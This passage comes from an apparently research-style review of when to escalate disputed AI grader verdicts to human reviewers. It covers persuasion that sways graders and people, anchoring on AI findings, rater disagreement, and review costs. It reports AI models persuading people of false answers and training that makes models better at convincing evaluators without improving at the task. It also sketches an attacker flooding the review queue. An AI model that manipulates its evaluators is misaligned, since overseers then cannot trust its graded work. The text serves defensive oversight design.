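Detecting a split takes no calls to the graders beyond the panel's votes. Other triggers need more calls, but they can flag cases on which the panel agreed.

One check is to reword the question or swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes. Whether this adds anything to the grader's own confidence depends on the grader. Li and colleagues swapped the order of 1,850 pairs of answers, and Jev changed its verdict on 95. It had been at least 90% confident in only 3 of those, so a 90% confidence cutoff would already have caught the other 92. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been that confident in 52% of the verdicts it changed. Averaging Gemini's probabilities over both orders raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.82 to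 0.91, but doing the same for Jev hardly changed its AUROC.

Rewording identifies verdicts that depend on presentation, but these may not be the verdicts that an argument would change. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, for example, a neutral request to reconsider would have flagged none of the verdicts that changed when challenged.

Challenging each verdict to see whether it changes is a more direct test of vulnerability, but it can flag too many cases. Appeals to authority changed 74% of verdicts in the same experiment, so a developer who can review only 170 of 1,000 cases would still have to choose among about 740. The developer could rank cases by using milder challenges or by counting how many different challenges each verdict survives, but a verdict that survives them all could still change in response to one the developer didn't try.

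A changed verdict should lead to a review, not simply replace the original. None of the nine graders in *Jagged Judges* was consistently robust under pressure, and none consistently changed its verdicts for the better. According to the study, most AI graders give a single verdict and probably never face an objection, so the most relevant of its tests for them is consistency under harmless changes. Tests that challenge a verdict are more informative where people can appeal.

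When the persuasion is already in the submitted work, the developer can try removing it by having a separate model rewrite the work in plain language, without flattery, claims of consensus or other appeals irrelevant to its quality. The panel would then grade both versions, and the case would go to review if the verdicts differed. Unlike a split, this could expose a text that had swayed every grader.

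The evidence for this trigger is indirect. On RM-Bench, Jev was right 85.4% of the time when the two answers shared a style and 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate, so making the styles match might recover up to 9 points. For GPT-6 the difference was less than 2 points. But RM-Bench uses ready-made versions of each answer, so it doesn't show whether a model could rewrite a manipulative answer without losing some of its merits or being swayed by it. Rewriting also can't remove persuasion that looks like content, such as a fake citation, which someone has to look up.

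## What happens when split cases reach people

Sending split cases to people helps only if people decide them better than the panel would. They may not, because in the jury research, irrelevant influences seemed to sway people most when the evidence was close. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, escalation sends them the cases where they are easiest to manipulate.

### People are also easier to sway when unsure

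Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how readily people follow an AI adviser that may be wrong. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

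In the last discussion, the question was always one the student was unsure about (21% confidence on average), and the model argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 79% of the students. In a later experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The model argued for a false answer and persuaded 42% of the students.

Part of this difference does not come from persuasion, since people who are unsure may change their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate from the students' stated confidence that 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment and about 3% in the later one. On this rough comparison, the model's arguments added about 39 percentage points to the switching rate in both experiments.

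More seriously, unsure students were no more likely to follow true arguments than false ones. The model persuaded 76% of them when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, and their accuracy was 51% before the discussion and 47% after it. Confident students could tell the difference to some extent. In their first discussions, which were about questions they felt sure of, the model persuaded 84% with true claims and 57% with false ones.

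Students learned to distrust a bad AI adviser only if they saw the right answer after each discussion. With this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students in the last discussion, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Reviewers of disputed cases may never learn whether they were right, so a developer could mix in some cases with known answers and tell reviewers whether they got those right.

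In these discussions, the adviser could answer objections, which submitted work can't do. When the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, it persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% in the discussions. A persuasive essay or solution would probably have an effect between these two.

Training may also unintentionally make AI output more persuasive. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a model to win human approval made it better at convincing evaluators without making it better at the task.

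### Seeing the graders' findings first

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a system in which AI graders look for faults in AI-generated video advertisements and people make the final decision. When reviewers could see the graders' findings, a majority of them marked the product as wrong in 58% of 280 scenes. Two people who reviewed the same scenes without seeing the findings marked it as wrong in 26% on average.

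Reviewers accepted 75% of the product grader's findings, while labels from people who had not seen the findings supported only 46%. The gap could be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one sees, but the findings may also have pointed out real faults that unaided reviewers missed. The two figures also come from different sets of scenes, and the first set probably contained more faults. Reviewers didn't accept everything they were shown, since they rejected 153 of the 187 pronunciation problems that another grader reported.

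Seeing the AI findings also made the reviewers more similar in how many scenes they marked. Without the findings, one of the two reviewers marked far fewer scenes than the other. With them, that reviewer marked 59%, close to the 64% that colleagues marked on the same advertisements. If reviewers agree because they all saw the same AI findings, a second reviewer adds little.

Other research has found weaker effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people given such advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Several studies found that people often override AI recommendations. The effect may depend on how much detail reviewers see, since a bare recommendation is less persuasive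 than a specific list of faults.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Cases that split a panel also tend to divide people. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset to five graders. All five were the same small model, with prompts that emphasised different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Vote entropy, a measure of how evenly the graders' votes were split, had an AUROC of 0.66 for identifying the quarter of items on which people had disagreed most. Adding a comparison of the graders' written reasons raised the AUROC to 0.72.

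Such disagreement is common. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined five years of moderation decisions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was disputed.

In one set of ratings that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* analyses, six people scored 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Each person rated from 0 to 4 how well the message described the change and how well it explained the reason for it. All six agreed on the description score for only 8.5% of the messages and on the reason score for only 21%. On about half the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

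Researchers often treat the median score as the correct one. But if six people give scores of 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4, the median is 3, which nobody chose. A reviewer who gives a 4 is then counted as wrong, although half of the raters gave the same score.

Comparing AI graders with the median human score can also make them look better than people, because a median is less noisy than one person's score. On messages whose reason scores were contested, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also compared each person with the median of the other five. This raised people's agreement to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not significant.

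Selecting contested cases creates another false advantage, because a rater who takes no part in the selection tends to look better than the raters whose disagreement determined it. On summaries of computer code that divided three human raters, GPT-4-turbo also seemed to outperform people. But when the researchers put one of the human raters in its place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater's apparent lead was 0.39 to 0.48, larger than GPT-4-turbo's lead of 0.26 to 0.30 on the same summaries. A developer who compares human reviewers with AI graders only on cases that split the graders may therefore overestimate what the reviewers add.

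Some contested cases have no single right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that institutions usually settle disputed terms through recognised procedures, with identifiable decision makers and a way to challenge the result. A single reviewer who chooses a reading without explaining it offers few of these safeguards. If reviewers could answer that the policy does not settle the case, the people who write the policy would at least learn of the gap.

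### What people can add

People's errors seem less alike than those of AI graders. Kohli's figure of 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for ten people implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17 between their errors, compared with 0.39 for the graders. Three people would then count as about 2.3 to 2.6 effective votes, slightly more than the 2.2 for all nine graders.

That estimate probably makes people look better than they are, because the right answer in Kohli's test was whichever label people had chosen most often. It also comes from ordinary sentence pairs, so people's errors could be more alike on work written to mislead them.

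Reviewers can also look for evidence the graders didn't have. They can open a cited paper, run a program or ask a specialist, although AI graders with tools can do some of this too.

Another way to give reviewers more information is to show them arguments for both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements. Others questioned a single copy that defended one statement, which might be false.

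Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debates, but went from 51% to 49% after the one-sided discussions. The debate group had started lower, and the difference between the final scores could be due to chance in groups of roughly 90 and 80 people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy on claims about COVID-19 similarly rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after one-sided advice. But AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after those debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

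Debate may also help unsure reviewers. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who started with low confidence improved by about 4 percentage points more than those who started with high confidence, although this difference was not statistically significant. Unsure people therefore did not seem to benefit less from debate. In the study by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, one-sided arguments left unsure students no more accurate.

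Reviewers could also use AI critiques, which point out possible flaws in a piece of work. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics can also invent problems, so reviewers have to check each criticism against the work.

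### Asking the same model again

A developer might try to avoid human review by asking an unsure grader to look again. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, which read titles and abstracts to decide which papers belonged in eight reviews of medical drugs. If the model reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "borderline", it received the paper again with scores from a separate classifier and a request to reconsider.

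This happened for 22.2% of papers on average, and the model never changed its decision. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that current models cannot usefully review their own uncertain decisions.

The result of exactly zero warrants caution. Asking twice about 22% of the papers should have increased the number of tokens processed by about a fifth, but the study reports almost the same number per paper as for a single request (323 and 324). The software also stored replies under labels that did not include the wording of the prompt, so it may sometimes have returned the first reply instead of making a second request. Still, the result fits Dutta and Moharir's finding that graders changed no verdicts after a neutral request to reconsider.

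### When the queue is too long

Human review also has to be affordable. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict when an AI moderator was wrong. The model used the moderator's probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported that the evidence was insufficient or the policy unclear. Most of the researchers work at the company Zefr.

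When GPT-4o-mini handled a set of text moderation cases, this combined score sent 148 of them to people. A simpler signal, the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers, sent 331. Bachar and colleagues report that the combined score reduced the total cost of errors and reviews to $38, from $127 with no review.

The paper's formula overstates the saving because it leaves the cost of each caught error out of the total and then subtracts it again. The paper gives enough information to estimate how many errors each signal caught and to recalculate the cost.

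| Signal for GPT-4o-mini | Cases reviewed | Errors caught, out of 150 (our estimate) | Reported cost | Cost counting each error once (our estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Gap between two likeliest answers | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Combined score | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |

The combined score still caught about as many errors with less than half as many reviews. But a review cost about 64% as much as an error in this study, so reviewing a case was worthwhile only if the moderator was more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the cases that the combined score escalated were wrong, so the saving was only about $4. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. If reviewers missed just 6 of the 100 errors, the reviews would cost slightly more than they saved.

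A lower threshold for escalation catches more of the relevant cases but sends people many more cases to check. In the screening study, one threshold flagged 14.5% of all papers and caught 21% of those that belonged in the reviews. A lower threshold flagged 42% of all papers and caught 53% of those that belonged.

Letting each model decide when to ask for help makes the queue harder to predict. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied how models made that decision in five areas, including content moderation and loan approval, and found that the confidence level at which models chose to act varied substantially.

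*LLM-Mod* (2024) notes that having too few human moderators for the number of posts often leaves them exhausted. Suppose a team has 34 hours of reviewer time for 170 split cases, or 12 minutes per case. If an attacker adds another 170 splits, that falls to 6 minutes. The team could limit how many reviews each user's submissions can trigger, so that one person can't use up all the reviewers' time.

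### Designing the review

The evidence on anchoring supports hiding the panel's votes until the reviewer, human or AI, has recorded a verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when shown information about an earlier evaluation.

However, hiding everything from reviewers has drawbacks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that suppressing the influence of earlier claims on AI graders could also remove helpful corrections. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who work without seeing any AI output get no support. A compromise is to let reviewers give a first verdict, then show them the graders' reasons without the vote count. If the system keeps the verdicts from before and after, the developer can check whether the reasons tend to correct reviewers or mislead them.

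Removing flattery and other irrelevant appeals before a person reads the work should also help. Flattery had the strongest association with success of the persuasive strategies that Jones and colleagues examined. But the most dangerous persuasion may look like evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that telling models to use information was the most effective strategy but also made their claims less accurate. Reviewers therefore need time to check the facts the verdict depends on, especially because human annotators can also defer to authority and overlook misinformation, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes.

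Adding human reviewers, like adding AI graders, helps only if each one is more likely than not to resist the persuasion. If three independent reviewers each have an 82% chance of following a misleading argument, as the unsure students did, a majority will follow it 91% of the time. If removing appeals and adding evidence reduced each reviewer's chance to 30%, a majority would follow it 22% of the time.

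Reviewers should also vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers after the debates by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident people produced the highest final accuracy, 65%. Discussion after the debates didn't improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after.

If the team in the earlier example gave every split case three reviewers, each review could last only 4 minutes. Alternatively, three people could spend 12 minutes each on about 57 cases, leaving the other 113 unreviewed. Starting with one reviewer and adding others only when that person is unsure would save time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But a persuasive text can make people more confident without making them more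 accurate. After GPT-4.5 had argued with the unsure students, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy did not improve. The team should therefore also send a random sample of confident verdicts to a second reviewer.
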